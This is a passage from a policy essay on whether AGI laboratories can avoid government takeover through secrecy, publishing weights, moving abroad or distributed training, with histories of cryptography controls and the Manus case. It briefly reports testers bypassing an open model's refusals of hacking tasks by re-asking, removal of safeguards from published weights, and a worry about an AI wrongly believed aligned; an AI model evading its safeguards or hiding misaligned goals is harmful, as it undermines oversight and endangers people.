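The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring companies to reveal that a project exists. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. It must also report serious incidents. But the act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, so it might not cover a project with no products there. Australia had no such reporting requirement when OpenAI's model got into Medicare. Information Age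 reports that the Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

Whistleblower laws instead protect individual employees who decide to report. In California, a developer may not punish staff who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns inside the company. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, anyone may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law, and no confidentiality agreement can remove that right. But building AGI is legal, so an employee who reported it only because they thought the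 government ought to know would have much weaker protection.

If such laws tripled each employee's yearly chance of talking, from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 employees would talk in a given year would rise from 63% to 95%. Nobody has measured the actual effect. An anonymous reporting channel inside the company could even reduce disclosures if managers used it to deal with complaints before employees took them to the government.

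### Help from one's own government

A laboratory may reasonably fear foreign spies more than its own government, and the government can do more about spies than a private security department can. It knows which foreign agencies are interested, and it can investigate job applicants and arrest people. But officials who do this will learn which researchers matter and what is worth stealing.

The more likely the state is to discover a laboratory's work anyway, the less secrecy the laboratory gives up by asking the state for help. Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance of losing its best model to a foreign power if it protects itself alone, and a 10% chance with government help. Help then reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. If the government would learn of the work only by helping, the laboratory should be indifferent when it minds the government knowing a fifth as much as it minds a foreign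 theft. If the government has an even chance of finding out anyway, the laboratory should accept help as long as it minds the government knowing less than two fifths as much as the theft.

Many people who want to keep government out of AGI research would give much more weight than that to what the government knows, because officials can act on what they learn, as they did when they heard about the weakness in Fable 5. A laboratory could reveal less by asking only for limited help, such as warnings about particular spies, without opening its research to officials. But officials could not then check the parts of the laboratory they were not allowed to see.

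Government help in keeping secrets has limits. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it had all the protection a government could give. The project's leaders had more success hiding it from Congress, which they feared would cut off the money.

### Kokotajlo changes his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company could probably keep AGI secret for some months. He guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

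However, Kokotajlo does not expect the project's leaders to keep the secret from the president. If they hid it from him and an employee spoke up, the White House might shut the project down. If the president already knew and wanted to protect the project from China, he would regard the employee as a traitor. The White House could also improve the project's security and discredit leakers. So even leaders who cared only about their own power would have reason to bring the president in early and then keep the secret from everyone else.

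He thinks this would go very badly. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, under time pressure and with few outside experts, since each new expert could leak. He thinks they would most likely end up with a superhuman AI that they wrongly believed shared their goals. If the AI did share their goals, the same small group would have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government.

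Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would set off a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win, and that the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcing a milestone would not speed them up much. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories are doing whether or not the American public does, and he came to think that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

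He had also assumed that companies must either keep a model completely secret or give it away. He now wants them to keep the weights from terrorists but tell the public what their best internal models can do. He suggests that they publish the case for each model's safety, let employees criticize it openly, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He says he is not confident in these particular policies.

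His prediction about the president is a guess about how leaders would behave, and some might distrust the White House too much to act as he expects. Anthropic's fight with the administration makes that easier to imagine than it was in 2025, when he published the essay. But the incentive he describes is real, so the president and a few security officials may learn of a secret project anyway. That would be a particularly bad way for secrecy to fail, because Congress, the courts and most of the civil service, which might restrain them, would not know about the project.

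One reader replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that openness would not help much either. The reader argued that developers who tell the president will lose control to him, by force or by subtler pressure, and that if they go public and try to set up a democratic process to decide the AI's goals, the government will notice and take that over too. The reader assumes a government that is both determined and competent, which the Navy of 1939 was not. Officials would learn a great deal under Kokotajlo's proposals, but so would the public, so a president who wanted to take over the project would have to do so in public.

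## Can researchers prevent a takeover by publishing their work?

Researchers could go much further than Kokotajlo suggests and also publish their methods and weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded these, a government cannot confiscate them and keep them to itself. But the government can download and use them too.

How well publishing protects a laboratory from a takeover depends on why the state wants the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory publishes everything it produces, so the state already gets the use of work worth 1 a year. If the state seized the laboratory, only a fraction k of that output would survive, but nobody else would have it. Let x be the extra value of having the work alone, as a share of its value when everyone has it. Ignoring taxes, the state gains from seizure only if k(1 + x) is above 1. If half the output survives, the work must be more than twice as valuable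 to the state when nobody else has it. A health ministry gains almost nothing by keeping a medical model to itself, so its x is close to zero. For a spy agency with a model that finds weaknesses in enemy computers, x could be very large, because an enemy with the same model could find and fix those weaknesses.

### Public-key cryptography

Researchers have beaten governments by publishing their work at least once. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by having someone carry it between them. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

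The method can be done by hand with small numbers. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3, raises 2 to the third power and sends Bob the result, 8. Bob secretly picks 4, raises 2 to the fourth power to get 16, and sends Alice the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. Alice raises 5 to her secret power and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Bob raises 8 to his secret power and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the key 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper could find the secret powers here by trial and error, but no existing computer could do so with well-chosen numbers hundreds of digits long.

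James Ellis at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found workable methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ made little use of the methods and kept them secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, who didn't know about this work, published the idea in 1976 in *New Directions in Cryptography*. The next year, three researchers at MIT invented a similar system called RSA, and *Scientific American* told readers they could get the paper by sending MIT a stamped envelope.

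In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was publishing much of this research, that its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. He wrote as a private member, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which denied prompting him to write. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for several months while it took legal advice. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

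In April 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act on two encryption devices, neither of which used public keys. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent one, and a group of inventors in Seattle had tried to patent the other, a cheap voice scrambler. The inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within six months. After that the NSA relied more on persuasion. In 1981 a study group proposed that cryptographers let the agency comment on their papers before publication, much as physicists had sent theirs to Breit. The arrangement was voluntary, and cryptographers kept publishing.

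Ten years later, the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over the possible illegal export of munitions, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Daniel Bernstein sued over the same rules in 1995, which put more pressure on the government.

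The government gave way on encryption controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a review, and let anyone publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

### Why the government gave way

By then the export rules were achieving little. A programmer could write the core of RSA in a few lines of code, and any home computer could run it. Strong encryption was also available abroad. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies were losing sales to these foreign products, and the companies' lobbying probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits.

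Having bigger computers didn't help the government much either. Using a longer key takes its owner an extra fraction of a second but multiplies the work of anyone trying to break the encryption, so a citizen with a cheap computer could keep out the NSA.

Publication ended the state's near-monopoly on strong codes, but the NSA still had some advantages. It could combine everything academics published with discoveries it kept secret. In the 1970s it knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes, more than a decade before academics published the method. Documents leaked in 2013 also described the NSA's efforts to weaken commercial encryption products.

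### Would it work for AGI?

A paper about training an AI model can be short, but it may leave out as much as BASF's patents did. Published weights avoid that problem because a user can run them without understanding how the developer produced them. They are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion one-byte numbers takes up about a terabyte, which someone with a fast connection can download in a few hours.

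Published models are fairly cheap to run. The UK's AI Security Institute had several models carry out long simulated attacks on computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But an owner of a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies, so a state with more computers than a citizen would get more work out of AGI. Cryptography was different, because a citizen's small computer could encrypt messages that a state's large ones couldn't break.

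The best open models are already outside the US, as encryption was. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have released some of the strongest, are all Chinese companies. This does not help researchers in China, because the Chinese government has power over those companies.

Cryptographers also had to publish only once. RSA, with longer keys, still protects messages almost fifty years later. A frontier model is out of date within about a year, so researchers who rely on publication to prevent a state monopoly have to keep publishing new models.

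### The case for openness

Goertzel and Pitt proposed openness partly because they distrusted closed groups and partly because they thought it would produce better AGI, since outsiders can find flaws in public code that a closed team would miss. Defense against governments was not their main purpose.

They admitted that their reasons were qualitative and that terrorists might turn an open project into something terrible. They took some comfort in how little terrorist groups use the dangerous knowledge already in print. They thought the people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working technology. This is less reassuring now that a model can supply much of the missing skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated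 cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

Bostrom (2016) concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the effect of openness on the chance of nationalization depends on what a laboratory shares. If it publishes its science and code, the work spreads to many groups in many countries, leaving less for a government to seize. Researchers used to sharing may also become more hostile to government control. But if the laboratory publishes what its models can do, officials can see when and where to intervene. By this reasoning, Kokotajlo's proposal to reveal capabilities but withhold weights is nearly the worst option for keeping the government out, though he had other aims.

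Openness also affects who is likely to build AGI first. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data. Bostrom noted that money can buy compute and that governments can control it to some extent, so openness would favor those who are already rich and powerful.

If ideas were scarcer than hardware, openness would help small groups instead. In Bostrom's simple model, AGI requires several separate ideas, and larger teams find each one faster. Suppose one researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea within a year. A team of ten then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is 6.5 times as high. If AGI needs five such ideas and nobody shares, the team is 6.5⁵, or more than 11,000, times as likely to find them all. If others have published four of the five, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one, and the lone researcher has a 10%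 chance of finding it within a year.

Bostrom wrote that it was unclear whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. Hardware is certainly a bottleneck at the frontier today, as Anthropic's commitment of hundreds of billions of dollars to it shows. Publication is therefore likely to help data center owners, and the governments that can give them orders, more than it helps a few clever people with an idea.

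Bostrom worried that openness would make the race closer. Suppose a laboratory needs six more months to make its AGI safe after finishing everything else. With a year's lead, it can take that time. If it has published everything, several competitors will be right behind it, and one of them may go ahead without the safety work. Openness would also make it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AGI, but he tentatively thought that closer competition would increase the risk of catastrophe overall. A close race could also alarm a government enough to make it step in.

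Researchers could avoid some of this by publishing now and stopping when AGI is near. But as Bostrom points out, their openness wouldn't credibly commit them to sharing AGI, because they can reverse it. OpenAI started out promising openness, but in 2023 it declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

### Who pays for open models?

Publishing a model's weights also makes research harder to fund, because any cloud company can then sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Suppose training costs $1 billion, and customers then want a billion jobs a year that cost $1 each to run. A laboratory that keeps its model closed and charges $3 a job makes a profit of $2 billion a year and recovers its investment in six months. If it publishes the weights, competition might push the price down to $1.10. Even if the laboratory keeps 30% of the business, it makes only $30 million a year and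 needs about 33 years to recover its investment.

Bostrom listed some reasons to invest anyway. The first developer can profit while others are still learning to use the work. It may own something else that the published work makes more valuable, and it can hire researchers who want recognition. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising, and Alibaba, which has released many open models, also sells cloud computing. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as models that customers could use online but not download.

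Following the leaders is much cheaper than leading. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch's estimates imply that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. So open research can survive on far less money as long as someone else goes first. Followers can learn from the leaders' models and even train on the models' answers. If a government took over the leading laboratories and stopped selling their models, followers would lose that help.

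A laboratory that wants to lead the field and publish everything needs a funder who can spend many billions of dollars without expecting a profit. Few funders other than governments can do this, so researchers who publish to prevent a government takeover may end up asking the government for money.

### How far behind are open models?

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in its previous study. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would be about seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI finds for the frontier, 14 points a year.

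AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two more recent results, from a cybersecurity index and from a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

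| Test | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, counting statistical ties | 4 months |
| The same index, if the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI's long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test, September 2026 | About 7 months |

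The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For example, Axios reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security vulnerabilities, but Epoch's cybersecurity index puts the same model at least six months behind. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open model at its release but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The gap could also be smaller than tests suggest, because AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, and some testers run them through outside companies that may degrade their performance.

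A lag of half a year would hardly matter to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to a general who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a few months' lead might be decisive. A state that seized the best laboratory would also get models the public had not seen. If Kokotajlo is right that a new capability exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it, that state would be roughly nine to fifteen months ahead of the best open model.

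Publishing the world's best model would close that gap, but a state with more compute could soon open it again. Suppose the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, and the state has nine times as much as anyone else. It would then work three times as fast, making nine months' worth of progress in three months and pulling six months ahead. If the others keep publishing, the state can add their results to its own secret ones, as the NSA did. The square root is only a guess, and a government might waste much of its compute, but publishing cannot keep everyone level while one side has so much more compute.

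### Stopping the next release

No government can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a government that wants to keep a model from others has to act before its release. In the United States, officials could send the developer an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The developer could claim a right to publish, but it is doubtful that weights count as speech, and the model might be obsolete before the courts decided. A company that wanted to give away a powerful hacking tool would probably get less public sympathy than the inventors of 1978 did. Its data centers would also make it easy for officials to find, unless it had spread the training across many smaller sites.

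Washington has much less influence abroad. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying the release of the weights to finish its safety work, so the restriction seems to have been its own decision. By October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity.

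To stop publication altogether, a government would need every capable developer in the world to keep quiet, which Szilard failed to achieve in 1939. If five developers each had an even chance of publishing and decided independently, the chance that none of them would publish would be only about 3%. But the decisions are not independent, because most of the leading publishers are in China, and a single decision in Beijing could silence all the Chinese ones.

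### Governments that like open models

Governments also promote open models for their own reasons. An institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B in 2023 for anyone to download. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly in the hope that American ones would become global standards. Chinese policy also favors open-source AI, which can win Chinese companies users abroad and make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

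A government can also use an open model without anyone's permission. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights suit states because no vendor can withdraw them or forbid a use. He exaggerates how close open models are to the frontier, but he is right that vendors lose this control. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. If it had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have removed the safeguards and used the model for both. Researchers who mainly object to what a government would do with their work therefore have a good reason not to publish it.

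### Is it safe to publish?

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban those who misuse it and fix its safeguards, but permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got around the refusal by asking again a few times. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

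Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar skills become freely available. If laboratories published their best models immediately, defenders would lose that time.

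People who favor openness reply that closed AI concentrates power. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think centralized solutions are inherently dangerous. They describe civilization as already a kind of superintelligence of people and machines, which serves human wishes imperfectly through voluntary exchange. They would rather strengthen that process than replace it with one designed system. But they say this requires trustworthy computer security, and they complain that the software industry has failed to adopt most of the necessary techniques, which date from the 1960s and 1970s. The attacks on Firefox suggest that this condition is still far from met. Open weights also don't spread power evenly, because anyone can download the files but access to compute stays unequal.

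*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a compromise for a future in which states run the leading AGI projects. States would publish their alignment methods, meaning techniques for making an AI do what its developers intend, but keep secret what makes their models powerful. The essay argues that publishing would give up almost no strategic advantage, though it acknowledges that some alignment methods also make models more capable. It also predicts that agencies will refuse to publish unless the law forces them. The essay warns that a regime with AI workers, soldiers and informers would face few of the checks that have limited past dictators. Publishing alignment methods could make accidents less likely everywhere, but it would do much less to protect citizens from their own government, because a dictator also wants an AI that reliably does what it is told.

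## Can a project move out of a state's reach?

Researchers who don't want to publish their work can try taking it to another country. Johann Friedrich Böttger, a 19-year-old apothecary's apprentice in Berlin, had convinced people that he could turn cheap metal into gold. He fled to Saxony in 1701 when the king of Prussia tried to take him into custody.

### The goldmaker of Dresden

Prussia wanted Böttger back, but Saxony's ruler, Augustus the Strong, was always short of money, so he locked Böttger up in Dresden and ordered him to make gold. When Böttger had made none after a few years, Augustus had the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus supervise him. Tschirnhaus was trying to make hard porcelain, which Europeans could then get only from East Asia at great expense. The two men made good progress in 1708, and after Tschirnhaus died that October, Böttger announced the invention to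 Augustus. The royal factory at Meissen began production in 1710. Historians still disagree about how much credit each man deserves.

Böttger escaped one ruler, but another with the same motive imprisoned him. He had attracted both by advertising an ability he did not have, and both believed him. A company that exaggerates how close it is to AGI could likewise attract a government before the company has anything worth taking.

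Augustus could not keep the secret of porcelain for long. In 1719, the year Böttger died, a Meissen craftsman named Samuel Stölzel escaped to Vienna and gave a rival factory the method. A year later Meissen in turn brought in a painter from the Vienna factory, Johann Gregorius Höroldt, who greatly improved Meissen's range of colors.

### Taxes and star inventors

*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) uses patent records to study whether high taxes drive the best inventors abroad. It follows inventors in the United States, Canada, Japan and five European countries from 1977 to 2000, and ranks them by how often later patents cited their work. The top 1% averaged 1,019 citations over their lifetimes, compared with 11 for the median inventor.

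A country that cuts taxes may become more attractive for other reasons at the same time. To account for this, the economists compared the top 1% of inventors with somewhat less successful ones in the same country and year. Both groups faced the same economy, but the top inventors were much more likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate. If a tax cut attracted more top inventors but not more of the others, the tax was probably the reason.

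Akcigit and colleagues measured the response to taxes as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of star inventors in a country when the share of income they keep after tax rises by 1%. It was about 1 for foreigners but only 0.03 for inventors in their home country. In the working paper's example, if the average country cut its top tax rate from 60% to 50%, it would attract 26% more foreign stars but keep only 1% more of its own.

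If people respond to a tax only by moving abroad, this elasticity equals e in the earlier tax example. A ruler maximizing revenue would then tax foreign stars at 50% (1/(1 + 1)) and native ones at 97% (1/1.03). The 97% is unrealistic, because the estimate comes from lower tax rates and people can also work less. But natives clearly have much less bargaining power than foreigners. In 1992 Denmark began taxing foreign researchers at a flat 30%, later 25%, for their first three years, while its top rate for everyone else was about 60%. The foreign share of its inventors then grew faster than in a weighted mix of similar countries.

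AI researchers at American laboratories may behave more like the foreign inventors, since many of them were born abroad. They also earn far more than most of the inventors did, so the same tax rate costs them more. But inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes when their employer did much of its research there, which would tend to keep AI researchers close to their laboratory. American citizens also owe US tax wherever they live. Even among the star inventors, only 4.6% ever moved to another country during their years in the data.

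The study measured reactions to taxes, so it provides little evidence of how many researchers would leave if an agency took over their laboratory. But it does include an example of a state closing its borders. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian inventors could hardly emigrate, whatever taxes other countries charged. Afterwards, the best of them tended to go where top tax rates were lower, with an elasticity of about 1.15.

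### Permission to travel

China has been making it harder for its AI researchers to leave. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but officials were now deciding whom to restrict by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer.

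In September the Chinese government began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). These reports rest on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect. People who need approval may still be allowed to leave.

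China has published other rules. Since September 15, the authorities have been able to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules or endanger "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warns that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

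The hold-up problem applies to people too, so the restrictions could drive away some of China's future researchers. The Straits Times points out that engineers who want an international career may leave while they are young, before officials consider them important.

The United States does not make AI researchers ask permission to travel, but it has some power over citizens abroad. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. In October 2022 the Commerce Department said that Americans, wherever they lived, would need a license to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some Americans then left their jobs at Chinese chip companies.

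### A company that moved to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports for its users. Butterfly Effect, the startup that built it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, the startup turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* notes that the deal, on its face, took place entirely outside China.

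The Chinese government disagreed, and its commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. The Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. On April 27, China's planning commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. This was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of an AI company under China's 2021 security review rules, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026) reports that in July China also tightened its control over companies expanding abroad.

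Meta gave up Manus. The startup's founders and investors bought it back, and by October it had raised more than $500 million from Tencent and others (Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026)). China denied the company to an American buyer, which was enough to defeat the purpose of the move, even though China did not take ownership and the founders may not even have lost money.

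The Singapore address probably mattered less than where the founders were. A company whose founders, families and investors had all left China would have been much harder to pressure. But everyone important would have to leave before officials noticed them, and the new travel rules make this less likely.

### What stays behind

Model weights are easier to move than people. But if the old country's government can still access the original copy, the move keeps only later models from that government, and researchers can train those models elsewhere only if they have enough compute.

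Compute is the hardest part of a frontier laboratory to replace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Few countries have data centers to match that spending. Even in China, the strongest rival to the United States, one of the best-known sites, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

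A new host country could build data centers, but it would need chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The US government also claims the power to restrict chips made abroad with American technology. So a laboratory that left the United States to escape its government would still need that government's permission, or at least its tolerance, to buy the best chips. The Gulf states had plenty of money and energy for AI in 2025 but had to wait for American export licenses.

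The researchers could also move abroad and keep renting American data centers over the internet. The US government could still cut off their compute, even if it had no power over them.

### Training over many sites

A project might train across many smaller sites instead of in one large data center, but that would not necessarily put it out of a state's reach. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one company could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among 23 sites in the United States. This would get around local shortages of electricity, but the government would still know which company was running the training.

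Distributed training might weaken government control if it uses computers belonging to many different people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes startups that hope to pool enough compute this way to rival the leading companies.

The main technical obstacle is slow internet connections. Computers training a model together normally exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model with 671 billion weights, one such exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

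A method called DiLoCo lets each computer process up to 500 batches alone before it exchanges updates with the others, and the model ends up only slightly worse. But this loss in quality grows with the number of computers. Using eight computers instead of one is like losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 computers, they would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to get the same result.

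The results so far are impressive for volunteers but tiny by frontier standards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone could help train. It learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *Agora* (July 2026) reported a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, trained over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. The training was 63% as efficient as a centralized system.

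Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives the figures below for these two models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Folding@home is a volunteer network that simulates proteins, and its row gives the figure for a hypothetical 100 days of training an AI model at the network's peak speed.

| Project | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
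|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Folding@home for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 times less |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | About 1,000 times less |
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | About 20,000 times less |

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the scale of AI training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, while frontier training had been growing fivefold. If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the technical problems were solvable but doubted that such projects would gather enough compute this decade. Funding is a bigger obstacle than the technical problems, because volunteers would have to match companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

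A project that anyone can join is also open to governments, so, like publication, it would not stop a state from using the result.

### Would the next government be different?

The earlier comparison between taxing and seizing applies to a laboratory in any country, so moving helps only if the new host state has less to gain from seizing it.

Some hosts might have more reason not to seize a project. Researchers who have already moved once can probably move again, so a seizure could ruin the laboratory. In a small country that depends on foreign companies, it would also scare other companies away. But newcomers have fewer political allies, and some cannot vote. The host may also be more desperate for money than the country they left, as Augustus was. Even a small state with no interest in an arms race might change its mind if it had the world's most powerful AI on its territory.

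A host country that wanted to leave the laboratory alone might be unable to protect it from other states. Tomasik suspected that other countries would shut down a safe haven for AGI, and Singapore did not protect Manus from Beijing.

A foreign offer can still reduce what the home government takes from a laboratory, even if the laboratory never leaves. Suppose a laboratory produces the same output every year, and another country offers to tax that output at 20%. By moving, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of two years' output in abandoned data centers and lost time. If it values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, it will stay as long as its tax at home is no higher than 20% + 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 40%. If it would lose only half a year's output, the limit would be 25%. Each new data center at home weakens the threat to move because it adds to what the laboratory would have to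 abandon.

A company can also bargain over where to build next. Anthropic has not yet spent most of the money it has committed to compute, so governments that want the construction jobs and tax revenue have a reason to offer it good terms now. But the offers may not help everyone at the company. Denmark, for example, lowered taxes for foreign researchers it hoped to attract but not for the Danes it expected to stay.

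Threatening to leave is riskier when a government's main concern is security, because a security agency may take away passports where a finance ministry might offer a lower tax. According to The Business Times, Chinese officials became more afraid of losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. The newspaper's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily connected to that sale, but researchers who want to follow Manus abroad now face more obstacles than its founders did in 2025.

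## Can a state bind itself to leave the research alone?

A government that wanted to keep a laboratory in the country could promise never to seize it. But a government that can make such a promise can usually withdraw it, and investors know this.

Suppose a group of data centers costs $100 billion to build and will bring in $200 billion over its life, with $60 billion of that going to the government in tax. Investors who trust the government expect to get $140 billion back, so they build. If they see a one in three chance of seizure without payment, they expect only $93 billion, so they don't build. The government then loses $60 billion in tax because investors don't trust it, even if it never meant to seize anything. The investors have reason to worry, because if half the output would survive a seizure, a government that took the finished data centers would get $100 billion instead of $60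 billion.

This is the hold-up problem from the government's side. The government needs to make a credible commitment, a promise that it either cannot break or would be worse off for breaking. In this example, breaking the promise would have to cost the government more than $40 billion.

### The king's creditors

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England found a way to make binding promises after 1688. Its Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt, much of it owed to London bankers.

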